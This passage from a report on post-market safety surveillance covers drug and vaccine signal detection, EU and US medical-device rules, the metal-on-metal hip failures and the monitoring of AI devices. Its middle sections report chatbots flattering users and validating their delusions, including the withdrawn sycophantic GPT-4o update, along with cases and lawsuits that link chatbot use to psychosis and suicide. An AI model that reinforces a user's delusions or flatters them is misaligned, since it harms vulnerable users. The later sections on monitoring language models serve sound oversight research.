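American agencies can now look for such an excess without waiting for reports. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up with health care organisations in 1990, links their members' vaccinations to their later diagnoses. The FDA built its Sentinel system in response to a 2007 law to do similar work for drugs. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format, run a program that the FDA sends them, and return summary counts, so most patient-level data never leave the organisation.

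Neither system depends on a doctor's suspicion, so both suit common events such as the heart attacks on rofecoxib.

Analysts calculate an expected count by multiplying the time people spent at risk by the background rate. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes doing this every month. The researchers counted the days vaccinated people spent in the risk period and multiplied them by the usual daily rate of each illness. They then reduced the result to allow for cases that had happened but had not yet reached the database.

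A wrong background rate can reverse a study's result. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the Datalink's team tried its methods on an old whooping cough vaccine. The team expected the old vaccine to cause more seizures than the newer version, but the data showed the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had changed over the years, most likely because the health care organisations had become better at collecting data, and this distorted the comparison.

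### Testing while the data arrive

Regulators want to check the data every week or month, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time if analysts apply it at ten evenly spaced points as the data accumulate. Sequential tests require stronger evidence at each check so that the false-alarm rate stays at 5% over the whole period.

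*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains an early sequential method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. It compares the hypothesis that the product has no effect with the hypothesis that it multiplies the risk by a fixed number r, such as 2. The analyst has to choose r in advance, although the true size of a new risk is unknown. MaxSPRT, the version common in vaccine safety, replaces r with the ratio that best fits the data so far.

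Suppose analysts have observed c cases and expected E. Under the Poisson model, the best-fitting mean is c. The test divides the probability of seeing c cases when the mean is c by the probability of seeing them when the mean is E. The logarithm of that quotient, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), simplifies to

LLR = c × ln(c/E) − (c − E).

If c is no greater than E, the LLR is set to 0. With 10 cases observed and 4 expected,

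LLR = 10 × ln(10/4) − 6 ≈ 9.16 − 6 = 3.16.

The analyst compares this with a critical value. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes how to find one by simulation. A computer generates, say, a million histories of a harmless product and records the highest LLR in each. The critical value is the lowest number that at most 5% of these highest LLRs exceed.

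For continuous monitoring that will run until 10 cases are expected, the tabulated threshold is about 3.47, so an LLR of 3.16 is not a signal. If the analysts had planned a single check, 10 cases would have been strong evidence, since a harmless product would produce 10 or more only 0.8% of the time. Continuous monitoring needs a higher threshold because it tests the data repeatedly. If an eleventh case arrived before the expected count changed, the LLR would rise to 4.13 and exceed the threshold.

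*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the standard Poisson version treats the background rate as known without error. If the true expected count in this example were 5, the LLR would be only 1.93, but if it were 3, the LLR would be 5.04, well above the critical value. A moderate error in the background rate can therefore matter more than the choice of test.

### What is easier with AI

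If a developer has kept the model version, system prompt, memory and settings, it can replay a conversation a thousand times and count how often the model supports a false belief. Drug assessors cannot repeat a patient's first dose this way. The developer can then replay the conversation with memory switched off to see whether the count falls. Benchmarks such as *DelusionEval* (2026) measure this kind of behaviour across chatbots.

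Replaying a conversation shows how the model behaves, but the user's messages are fixed. If the model had questioned a delusion in the third message, the real user might have argued, logged off or phoned a friend instead of sending the next message in the transcript. So a replay can show that a model encourages delusions, but not that the encouragement made anyone ill.

Developers can also withdraw a version from everyone on the same day, which is dechallenge for a whole population. Assigning users to versions at random is better still because, with enough users, the groups will be similar in age, illness, sleep and reasons for using the product, as well as in traits nobody measured. Technology companies already run such comparisons to see which version people prefer.

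### What is harder

A developer sees what users type, but not how they slept, what medicines they take or whether psychosis runs in the family. These facts largely determined Ms. A's score. Mania can also cause heavy chatbot use, because someone entering a manic episode sleeps little, talks a lot and has racing thoughts, and a chatbot is available all night. Investigators would therefore find heavy use before the hospital admission whether it caused the mania or resulted from it. Dated logs may help to distinguish these cases if they show whether the strange beliefs or the long nights of chatting came first.

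Checks of single conversations can miss harms that develop slowly. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) reports that few developers monitor psychological outcomes beyond acute crises, and proposes tracking how a user's conversations change from one session to the next. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* makes a similar case, arguing that risk rarely appears at one tipping point.

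Developers' logs rarely show what happened to users afterwards, and health records rarely mention that a patient used a chatbot. A prescription normally creates a pharmacy bill, which Sentinel uses to identify who took a drug. No comparable process adds chatbot use to medical records, so it appears there only if a clinician asks about it and writes down the answer.

### Warnings, cases and lawsuits

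The link between chatbots and delusions has gone through most stages of a drug safety investigation. It began with a prediction in August 2023, when the Danish psychiatry researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might trigger or maintain delusions in people prone to psychosis. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard (2025) acknowledges that this was only speculation at the time. The proposed mechanism was sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter users, which could strengthen an odd belief a little with each exchange.

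Press reports and lawsuits came before most of the medical literature. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites the widely covered suicides of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, who had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, aged 16, who had used ChatGPT. Both families sued. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that in November 2025 seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of causing severe psychological harm, including psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide.

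OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The number of referrals does not settle whether ChatGPT caused his death, because a long conversation can contain both referrals and dangerous answers. Lawsuits may produce some of the best-documented cases, since courts can order companies to hand over complete logs.

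Doctors' case reports vary in how strongly they implicate the chatbot. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he came to believe that he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and the chatbot consistently supported these beliefs. Doctors found no physical illness or drug use. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. This case implicates the chatbot more strongly than Ms. A's because it has fewer competing explanations.

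*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man diagnosed with manic psychosis caused by a substance. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, which may have made the episode worse without starting it.

### The withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI later said that users in small-scale tests had liked the new version, while some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

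This could have been a useful dechallenge, but it shows very little about delusions. The update was in use for only a few days, but the published cases often developed over weeks. The version that replaced it was still GPT-4o. Nobody was counting psychiatric admissions among its users before, during and after the change.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, studied when the harm began in 185 accounts that the Human Line Project had collected from users and their families. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the delusions in 50 of them. Four accounts described a death by suicide. Of the 86 accounts with a date, most placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. That period began with the sycophantic update and a new ChatGPT feature that drew on earlier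 conversations.

An update that lasted a few days cannot by itself explain a six-month cluster. The memory feature could explain it better, and so could the way the reports were collected. The survey opened in August 2025, after a summer of press coverage, and people tend to report recent events. The form for relatives also asked directly whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, which may be one reason this was the most common delusional theme. Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and draw no conclusion about cause or prevalence.

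### A share of users without a background rate

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The two groups overlap. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted these shares into 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

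These are large numbers of people in apparent distress, and they justify the effort to make ChatGPT respond well. They do not show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress. To estimate that, someone would need to know how many of the same people would have shown the same signs without it:

- If the background rate were also 0.07%, ChatGPT would have caused no net increase.
- If it were 0.035%, ChatGPT would have doubled the rate and added 280,000 people a week.
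- If it were 0.1%, users would be doing better than expected.

The estimate of 0.07% is consistent with all three. General statistics on mental illness can't show which is correct, because they count diagnoses or survey answers over months or years, while OpenAI counted signs of mental illness in one week's conversations. ChatGPT's users also differ from the general population in age, country and health.

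The 0.07% figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that its detection system has to tolerate false positives to find enough of the real cases. If only 0.01% of users really had these symptoms, and the system caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else, it would flag 0.069% of users, almost exactly the published figure. About 87% of those flags would be wrong.

Case reports also need to be compared with background rates. Roughly 25 in 100,000 people develop a first psychosis each year. Among 800 million users, that would be about 200,000 people a year even if chatbots were harmless. If 1% of users talked to the chatbot for hours a day, about 2,000 of those new patients would be heavy users by coincidence. A few hundred reports of psychosis after heavy use therefore can't show that the rate is higher than the background rate, but it could still be higher because many cases go unreported.

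The company replied to its critics partly by pointing to background rates. It wrote that mental health symptoms are "universally present in human societies", so some users of any product this popular will have them. It also reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped it change the product, and that the latest GPT-5 update had cut undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65% in recent traffic, compared with the August version. Clinicians who compared answers directly found 39% fewer undesired ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o for psychosis and similar problems, and 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm.

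These results measure the chatbot's answers, and the company gave no figures on what happened to users. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded in *The New York Times* the next day. Adler objected that the company had published the shares without earlier months for comparison. Monthly figures would be an improvement, because a jump after a release would at least be a signal. They would need a stable method of counting, and OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

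### Studies of patient records

Hospital records avoid some of the problems of volunteered stories, because the patients did not come forward to complain about AI. Researchers in Denmark and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee have searched such records for mentions of chatbots.

| Source | Who was counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week | All users that week | 0.07% |
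| Denmark | 38 patients whose mental illness a chatbot seemed to have worsened | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 0.07% |
| Vanderbilt | 28 patients with psychosis that chatbot use had worsened | 215,712 mental health patients | 0.013% |

The matching 0.07% is a coincidence. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) write in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but a share of patients over more than three years cannot confirm a share of users or messages in one week. The Danish share is probably higher than Vanderbilt's partly because the Danish researchers also counted harms such as suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

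Both hospital figures leave out patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg" and attributes part of their increase to greater awareness among staff. The Danish researchers state that their study does not document a direct causal link.

The Vanderbilt study added comparison groups. Seventeen of the 28 affected patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis (18%) who had used AI for ordinary things such as recipes, and 8 of 28 (29%) whose delusions featured AI but who had no recorded chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Alternatively, clinicians may ask more about recent habits when a patient first becomes psychotic.

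Everyone in these groups already had psychosis, so the comparison can't show whether chatbot users develop it more often than other people. The researchers also judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of the 28 cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

The study also found that 24 of the 28 interactions entered the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. About 57% of the study period came after the release, so an even spread would have put 16 of them after it. Growth in chatbot use and in clinicians' awareness could account for much of the excess. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

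To calculate an expected number of cases, a hospital would first need to know how many of its patients use chatbots and how much they use them. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* estimates, from surveys of the public and of chatbot users, that roughly 25% to 50% of people use them for mental health, but notes that there are few estimates for patients.

### What experiments have shown

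Randomised studies so far have mostly measured milder outcomes. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes one that assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots were less satisfied with in-person contact afterwards and more likely to return to the chatbot. This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change how people feel about their relationships, but it is not direct evidence about psychosis, which is too rare to study in a small trial.

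Another trial compared ways of talking to a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that went without one. It could show which kind of use was worse, but not whether using a chatbot was worse than not using one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people, but this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

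Some chatbots may help users' mental health. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a system built for mental health support. Participants reported greater resilience, but their negative feelings did not change significantly. The trial is weak evidence about general chatbots, just as a trial of one antidepressant does not show that another is safe.

By late 2026, logs from several cases showed that chatbots had reinforced delusions in some people, which probably made some of them worse. Nobody had shown how often chatbots cause psychosis or suicide in people who would otherwise have stayed well. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, is more cautious and concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

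### How large a decisive study would need to be

A developer could settle much of this during an ordinary release. Suppose it gave a new version to a random half of the participating users and kept the other half on the old one for three months. If 25 in 100,000 people develop a first psychosis each year, about 6 in 100,000 users on the old version would do so in those three months. If the new version doubled the risk, a study with about 360,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

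Few drug trials could recruit that many people, but it is less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Detecting a 10% increase in risk would take about 26 million people per group, which in total is about 7% of weekly users. Among 800 million people, such an increase would mean 20,000 extra cases a year.

The developer would not need to give anyone a version it believed to be harmful, since it would only be staggering a release it already planned. Independent monitors could run a sequential test on the results and stop the comparison early if one group did worse. Participants would have to agree to let researchers link their accounts to their health records, and people who are becoming paranoid may be the least likely to agree. The study would compare only two versions of one chatbot, so detecting a harm common to both would still require a group of people who used no chatbot.

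## Planned surveillance under medical-device rules

A study like that needs someone with a duty to run it. Device law creates such duties by making manufacturers plan, before they sell a product, how they will look for harm. The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. Under Articles 83 to 89, a manufacturer must gather data on each device throughout its life, compare the results with what it expected, and correct the device if necessary.

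### The surveillance plan

The amount of surveillance work depends on the device's risk class, which runs from class I (simple products such as bandages) to class III (such as pacemakers and hip implants). Article 83 requires a surveillance system that "actively and systematically" collects data on quality, performance and safety. The manufacturer must use the data to update the instructions, its assessment of benefits and risks and, where needed, the design.

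Article 84 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* requires a written plan, and Annex III sets out its contents. Sources of data include complaints, technical literature, registers of patients or devices, and public information about similar devices. The plan must include a way to compare the device with similar products on the market, as well as indicators and threshold values for deciding whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The manufacturer therefore has to specify which results would be concerning before it has any.

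The checklist in TGA's *Conformity assessment procedures consultation paper appendix 4* also includes tools for tracing devices that need correction, and either a plan for post-market clinical follow-up or a reason for not having one. In clinical follow-up, the manufacturer collects new data on patients who have the device, for example by tracking a group for several years. The *Guide to Post-Market Clinical Follow-up Requirements Under EU MDR (2017/745)*, from the consultancy NAMSA, says that follow-up should also look for systematic misuse and off-label use, to check that the device's stated purpose is correct. This is one of the few duties that requires a manufacturer to look for things it did not plan for.

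Manufacturers of devices in class IIa and above must also write periodic safety update reports and update them at least every year for classes IIb and III, and at least every two years for class IIa. Each report gives the volume of sales, an estimate of the number and characteristics of the people using the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. These figures provide denominators for calculating rates of harm, which spontaneous reports lack. For class III devices and implants, a notified body (an organisation that governments authorise to certify devices) reviews the report.

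### Incident deadlines

Under the Regulation, a serious incident is one that led or might have led to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health, or a serious public health threat. Article 87 sets the reporting deadlines, which run from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident.

| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days |
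| Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The manufacturer must report an incident once a causal link is "reasonably possible", and must also report if it is unsure whether the incident qualifies. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The exception is expected side effects that the manufacturer has already documented and quantified, which it monitors as a trend.

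American law has a similar category for near misses. A manufacturer must send the FDA a malfunction report if a device failed in a way that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if the patient was unharmed. The FDA once wanted reports of deaths and serious injuries within 5 days and malfunctions within 15. *Global Guidance for Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* (2006), from the IMDRF's predecessor, the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), explains that the agency received so many follow-up reports that it moved to 30 days for most cases. Manufacturers' data showed that more than half of investigations took over two weeks. A short deadline therefore mostly brings in unfinished reports, which are adequate as warnings but not as explanations of what went wrong.

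The EU may loosen its deadlines too. In December 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) reports that manufacturers would get 30 days instead of 15 to report less critical serious incidents. For class IIb and III devices, they would update the safety report after the first year and then every two years, or after a significant change. Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December, so the changes were not yet law.

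### Trend reporting

Article 88 covers some minor but widespread harms that the seriousness test misses. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents and expected side effects. *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024), a draft from the EU member states' Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), gives examples such as skin irritation from a device worn on the body and abdominal pain in the weeks after a doctor fits a contraceptive coil.

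The basic calculation divides the number of events in a period by the amount of use in that period. GHTF calls the result the observed incidence. The manufacturer compares this incidence with the rate it expects, called the baseline, and with the top of the normal range, called the threshold. The Regulation doesn't prescribe a statistical method, so the plan has to name one, along with the observation period.

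Suppose a company sells a glucose sensor that patients wear on the arm. Based on earlier models, it expects 0.20% of users to report skin irritation each month, or 100 of its 50,000 users. A count of that size typically varies by about 10 through chance, so the company sets its threshold three times that amount above the expected count, at 130 reports, or 0.26%. Chance alone would push the count above the threshold in fewer than one month in 500. Under its plan, the company files a trend report after two consecutive months above the threshold, provided that the rise affects the balance of benefit and risk.

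| Month | Users | Irritation reports | Observed incidence | Above 0.26%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50,000 | 104 | 0.21% | No |
| February | 60,000 | 138 | 0.23% | No |
| March | 60,000 | 168 | 0.28% | Yes |
| April | 60,000 | 174 | 0.29% | Yes |

February's count rose by a third, but much of the increase came from new users. In March and April, 60,000 users should have produced about 120 reports a month, but the company received 168 and 174. The rise now meets the statistical test.

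The company must still decide whether the rise could significantly change the balance of benefit and risk, and whether the risk is unacceptable compared with the benefits. It may decide not to report the rise if the irritation clears up in a day, but it should report it if patients are taking the sensor off and missing dangerous drops in blood sugar.

The company's choice of baseline matters just as much. If it had expected an irritation rate of 0.25%, the same method would have set the threshold at about 0.32%, and no month in the table would have crossed it. A manufacturer that wants to file few trend reports therefore has a reason to set a high baseline. But the technical documentation records the choice, so a regulator can ask how the manufacturer chose it.

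An inflated denominator can also hide a problem. If the company added 60,000 users in countries where nobody collects complaints, April's 174 reports would be divided by 120,000 users, giving a rate of 0.15%, below the baseline. GHTF therefore advises manufacturers to count only markets with established reporting. Under the 2024 MDCG draft, they would include events from around the world, but the rate is accurate only if the user count covers the same markets as the events.

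If a trend report leads to a correction, the draft treats the correction as effective once the number of events falls below the threshold and no new countries are affected. A manufacturer that decides to do nothing must justify that decision, and the authority can order it to act.

### A new kind of harm has no baseline

Manufacturers need past data to identify a trend, and they have none for an unforeseen harm. Suppose the sensor's users start reporting vivid nightmares, which nobody included in the risk analysis. A later draft, MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), says the manufacturer should send an incident report if a case is serious. If it isn't, the manufacturer should analyse it, update the risk file and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. From then on, the event counts as "expected" and the manufacturer monitors it for increases.

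The procedure is sensible, but the regulator may not hear about the nightmares at this stage. Manufacturers can also use the first year's rate as the baseline, so a harm that was common from the start never produces an upward trend. GHTF's older guidance is stricter and says that a manufacturer with too little information for a credible baseline should report each adverse event individually. That seems the better rule for a product whose harms are poorly understood, although it would be expensive for one with millions of users.

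The 2025 draft does allow manufacturers to look for harms that have no code yet. They must use the IMDRF's codes when they file a trend report, but they can group events however they like when searching for trends. A company could treat nightmares, insomnia and daytime confusion as one group without waiting for a new code.

Article 90 of the Regulation also requires the European Commission and member states to monitor the EU's central device database for signals of new risks. They could use it to notice when several companies receive the same odd complaint, but it contains only what manufacturers and authorities have entered.

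### Correcting a device already in use

After a serious incident, Article 89 requires the manufacturer to investigate without delay. The manufacturer must tell the authority before altering the device in a way that could affect later evaluation of the cause. The authority can monitor the investigation, intervene in it or start its own.

If the device needs a field safety corrective action, such as a recall, a repair or new instructions, the manufacturer must send users a notice that explains the risk "without understating" it and tells them what to do. The manufacturer also enters the notice in the central database, where the public can read it.

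The rule about altering devices would be useful for AI, because a developer can replace a faulty model within hours and leave investigators with nothing to examine. If the developer kept an exact copy of the old version and its settings, it could protect users at once and still preserve the evidence. Recalling an implant is far harder than replacing a model, since surgeons may have to operate again on thousands of people.

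### Metal-on-metal hips

Metal-on-metal hip implants show how badly surveillance can fail when it depends on the manufacturer. The case predates the Medical Device Regulation and helped make the argument for stricter rules. In these implants, a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. Wear can release cobalt and chromium, which may damage nearby tissue, and some patients then need a second operation, called a revision, to replace part or all of the implant.

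DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched its ASR hip in 2003. Australia's joint registry, which records hip replacements nationwide and links each one to any later revision surgery, identified an unusually high revision rate in 2007. DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after selling about 93,000. By then, the registry for England and Wales showed that surgeons had revised about 12% of one version and 13% of the other within five years, while British guidance accepted 10% over ten years.

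No single surgeon could easily have seen this. With 30 ASR patients, a surgeon would expect about four revisions in five years at the 13% rate, compared with one or two at the rate the guidance allowed. The extra revisions could be due to bad luck or poor technique, and DePuy did point to how surgeons positioned the cup. A registry can test that explanation by comparing results across many surgeons and implants.

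The problem extended beyond one brand. In a 2012 *Lancet* paper, Smith and colleagues analyzed 402,051 hip replacements from the registry for England and Wales, including 31,171 metal-on-metal hips with a stem in the thigh bone. Surgeons had revised 6.2% of the metal-on-metal hips within five years. Younger and more active patients tended to get these implants, which could have explained some of the excess revisions, so the researchers compared people of similar age and sex. Among younger women, the five-year revision rate was 6.1% for one large metal-on-metal size and 1.6% for a common metal-on-plastic hip.

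DePuy knew how many hips it had sold but did not automatically hear about every revision, while the registries had both the number of hips implanted and a complete count of revisions. The company's internal data could also show worse results than it reported publicly. In a 2013 trial, lawyers presented an internal analysis from 2011 estimating that nearly 40% of ASR hips would fail within five years.

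Section 522 of the main US drug and device law lets the FDA order a manufacturer to study a device after it goes on sale. The power covers certain moderate- and high-risk devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences and those that stay in the body for over a year. An ordered study can measure a known problem well, but somebody has to notice the problem first. In May 2011 the FDA sent 145 such orders to 21 makers of metal-on-metal hip implants, nine months after the ASR recall and about four years after the Australian registry's first warning.

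Registries also have limits. They count revisions, so a patient who lives with a painful hip but never has another operation is counted as a success. The worldwide recall also came three years after the Australian warning. Still, a registry can reveal a faulty implant even if no doctor suspects it, and the manufacturer can't choose which failures are included. Chatbots have no equivalent of a revision operation that someone records every time.

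### What reports on medical AI contain

AI-enabled medical devices already fall under device law, so they provide the closest direct test of these methods. *More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) examines 266 reports that the FDA received on machine-learning devices between 2015 and October 2021. About 16% described actual harm, and 66% described a hazard that could have caused harm.

Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events, for example when equipment captured an unusable image. Only 7% involved the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as the events caused by device problems. A test of the algorithm alone would miss many of these problems, because the software may work well when the data is good and the user understands its limits.

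Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports on 823 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the 943 reports. The two most prominent were a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, so we can learn very little from the total about the hundreds of AI tools that read scans.

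Hundreds of devices have no reports, more likely because many of their errors look like routine events in medical care than because the devices are very safe. If software misses a tumour and the radiologist finds it, the radiologist corrects the result without reporting the error. If both miss it, the diagnosis comes months later, and people may not think to blame the software.

Babic and colleagues also argue that the FDA's reporting system has no good way to record problems such as drift, in which a model's accuracy changes as patients or medical practice change. Bias is similarly hard to report. To learn whether a model misses more tumours in Black patients than in white patients, someone has to compare error rates across many patients, including those for whom nobody filed a report. A report of one missed tumour can't show this. The IMDRF's code for AI training or validation problems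 is useful only after a manufacturer has found such a problem.

### Testing for drift

Active monitoring would fill much of this gap, but few manufacturers appear to promise it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure matches a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, who searched the FDA's public summaries of 692 AI devices for a prospective post-market study. Some manufacturers may have plans that the summaries leave out, so 9% is a better measure of publicly disclosed plans than of actual practice.

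Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for instance because a hospital buys a new scanner. In label shift, the frequency of the condition changes, as with flu in winter. In concept drift, the same inputs start to mean something different, perhaps because doctors have adopted a new definition of the disease. Any of these changes might leave the model's accuracy intact, so they propose testing separately for a shift and for worse performance.

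The performance test uses a tolerance, τ, which is the largest drop in performance the hospital will accept. If M₀ is performance before deployment and M₁ is performance now, the test checks whether the data rule out M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ.

Suppose software detected 90% of pneumonia cases in a test on 1,000 patients with the disease, and the hospital will tolerate a drop of five percentage points. It now checks 200 recent patients with confirmed pneumonia and finds that the software detected 80%. The drop is 10 points, or five more than the tolerance, and its standard error is

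√(0.9 × 0.1/1,000 + 0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.030.

The excess of 0.05 is about 1.7 standard errors, just enough to be significant in a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. With only 100 confirmed cases, the same excess would be about 1.2 standard errors, and the hospital couldn't conclude that the drop exceeded its tolerance. The number of confirmed cases is the limiting factor because a doctor has to establish the right answer independently of the software, sometimes months later.

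Averages can also hide a serious failure. If detection fell from 90% to 60% among a tenth of the patients and stayed the same for everyone else, overall detection would fall to 87%. That is within the tolerance, but the software would be missing four in ten cases in one group. The hospital therefore needs to test subgroups too, each of which has fewer confirmed cases. Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to predictive models, and treat monitoring as unsolved even for those.

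### Agreeing on changes in advance

Manufacturers may need to retrain a model when its accuracy drops, but device law normally requires a new review for significant changes. A 2022 US law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them, and their risks. If a change stays within the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

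For the pneumonia software, a plan might allow retraining on scans from a new scanner, as long as detection stays above 88% on a fixed test set and in each age group. The company would restore the old version if the new one did worse in use. The pending European reform would let a manufacturer agree on such a plan with its notified body, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*.

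These plans help surveillance because they tie each version to a test and a date. But they cover only changes that someone can describe beforehand. A new general-purpose model may improve at medicine, become more flattering and start refusing different requests, all at once. A developer could promise to run a fixed set of tests before each release but could not give a regulator a complete list of what would change.

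The FDA has also begun to address performance monitoring. Its January 2025 draft guidance encouraged manufacturers of AI devices to include monitoring plans in their applications. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure these devices' performance in real use and what should trigger a response to drift, but said its questions did not set new requirements. That November, its digital health advisers discussed mental health devices built on generative AI. A drop in performance is much harder to define for these devices than for one that detects pneumonia.

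### Failure without an intended purpose

Every calculation above depends on knowing what the product is for. A glucose sensor should measure glucose, and a hip implant should stay in place. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a product's intended purpose is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in its promotional and clinical documents. So a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims is usually not a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

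Google staff and outside health-quality experts examine this problem in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026). An older model might only find lung cancer on CT scans, so one test could cover its task, but a general model may have thousands of tasks. The article also warns that tracking complaints and serious incidents is unlikely to be enough to monitor a general model, because users' questions differ from the test questions and keep changing as people learn what the model can do.

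Their solution is to start from "critical user journeys", which are descriptions of a type of user, their goal and the steps they take. One journey is a member of the public checking symptoms, where the greatest danger is that the model fails to tell them to seek urgent care. Another is a doctor summarising notes, where the main danger is a factual error or omission. Developers would also test likely misuse. This gives evaluators something definite to measure, but they have to choose the journeys, so the journeys won't include uses that nobody has thought of.

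### Monitoring by capability

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose that hospitals using one general model for many tasks instead group those tasks by capability, such as summarising, translating, answering questions or maintaining safety guardrails, and monitor each capability. They argue that monitoring designed for older models assumes performance declines gradually as patients become less like the training data. A language model isn't trained for one clinical task in one population, so its failures may come from prompts, outdated knowledge or the way staff use it.

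Their example is a hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out important information. The errors seem random when each task is reviewed separately, but reviewing them together shows that the model omits facts when the input is too long.

Grouping helps here for the same reason that combining scattered MedDRA terms does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three jobs each produce 1,000 documents a month, of which 10 normally have a serious omission. This month each job has 15. If errors are independent, chance would produce 15 or more in a given job about 8% of the time, so no single job looks alarming. Together the jobs have 45 when 30 are expected, and chance would produce 45 or more only about 0.6% of the time. If 30 of the 45 came from the longest tenth of the inputs,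 staff would also know where to look for the cause.

Grouping can also weaken a signal. If discharge instructions had 25 omissions and the other two jobs had 10 each, the total would still be 45, but the evidence of a problem would be much stronger for discharge instructions alone than for the group. The hospital should therefore calculate both grouped and separate results. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

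The proposal has not had a real test, and its example is hypothetical. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that their list of capabilities is incomplete and that people can't check every measure by hand. They suggest using a second language model to screen the output and pass suspicious cases to human reviewers. That second model needs checking too, particularly if it shares the first one's weaknesses, because the reviewers would never see the failures it missed.

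They also raise a practical problem with corrective action. If staff lose the skill to write discharge summaries themselves, the hospital may be unable to switch off a faulty model. They propose that staff regularly practise important tasks without AI. Device regulators can order a recall, but it works only if people have an alternative.

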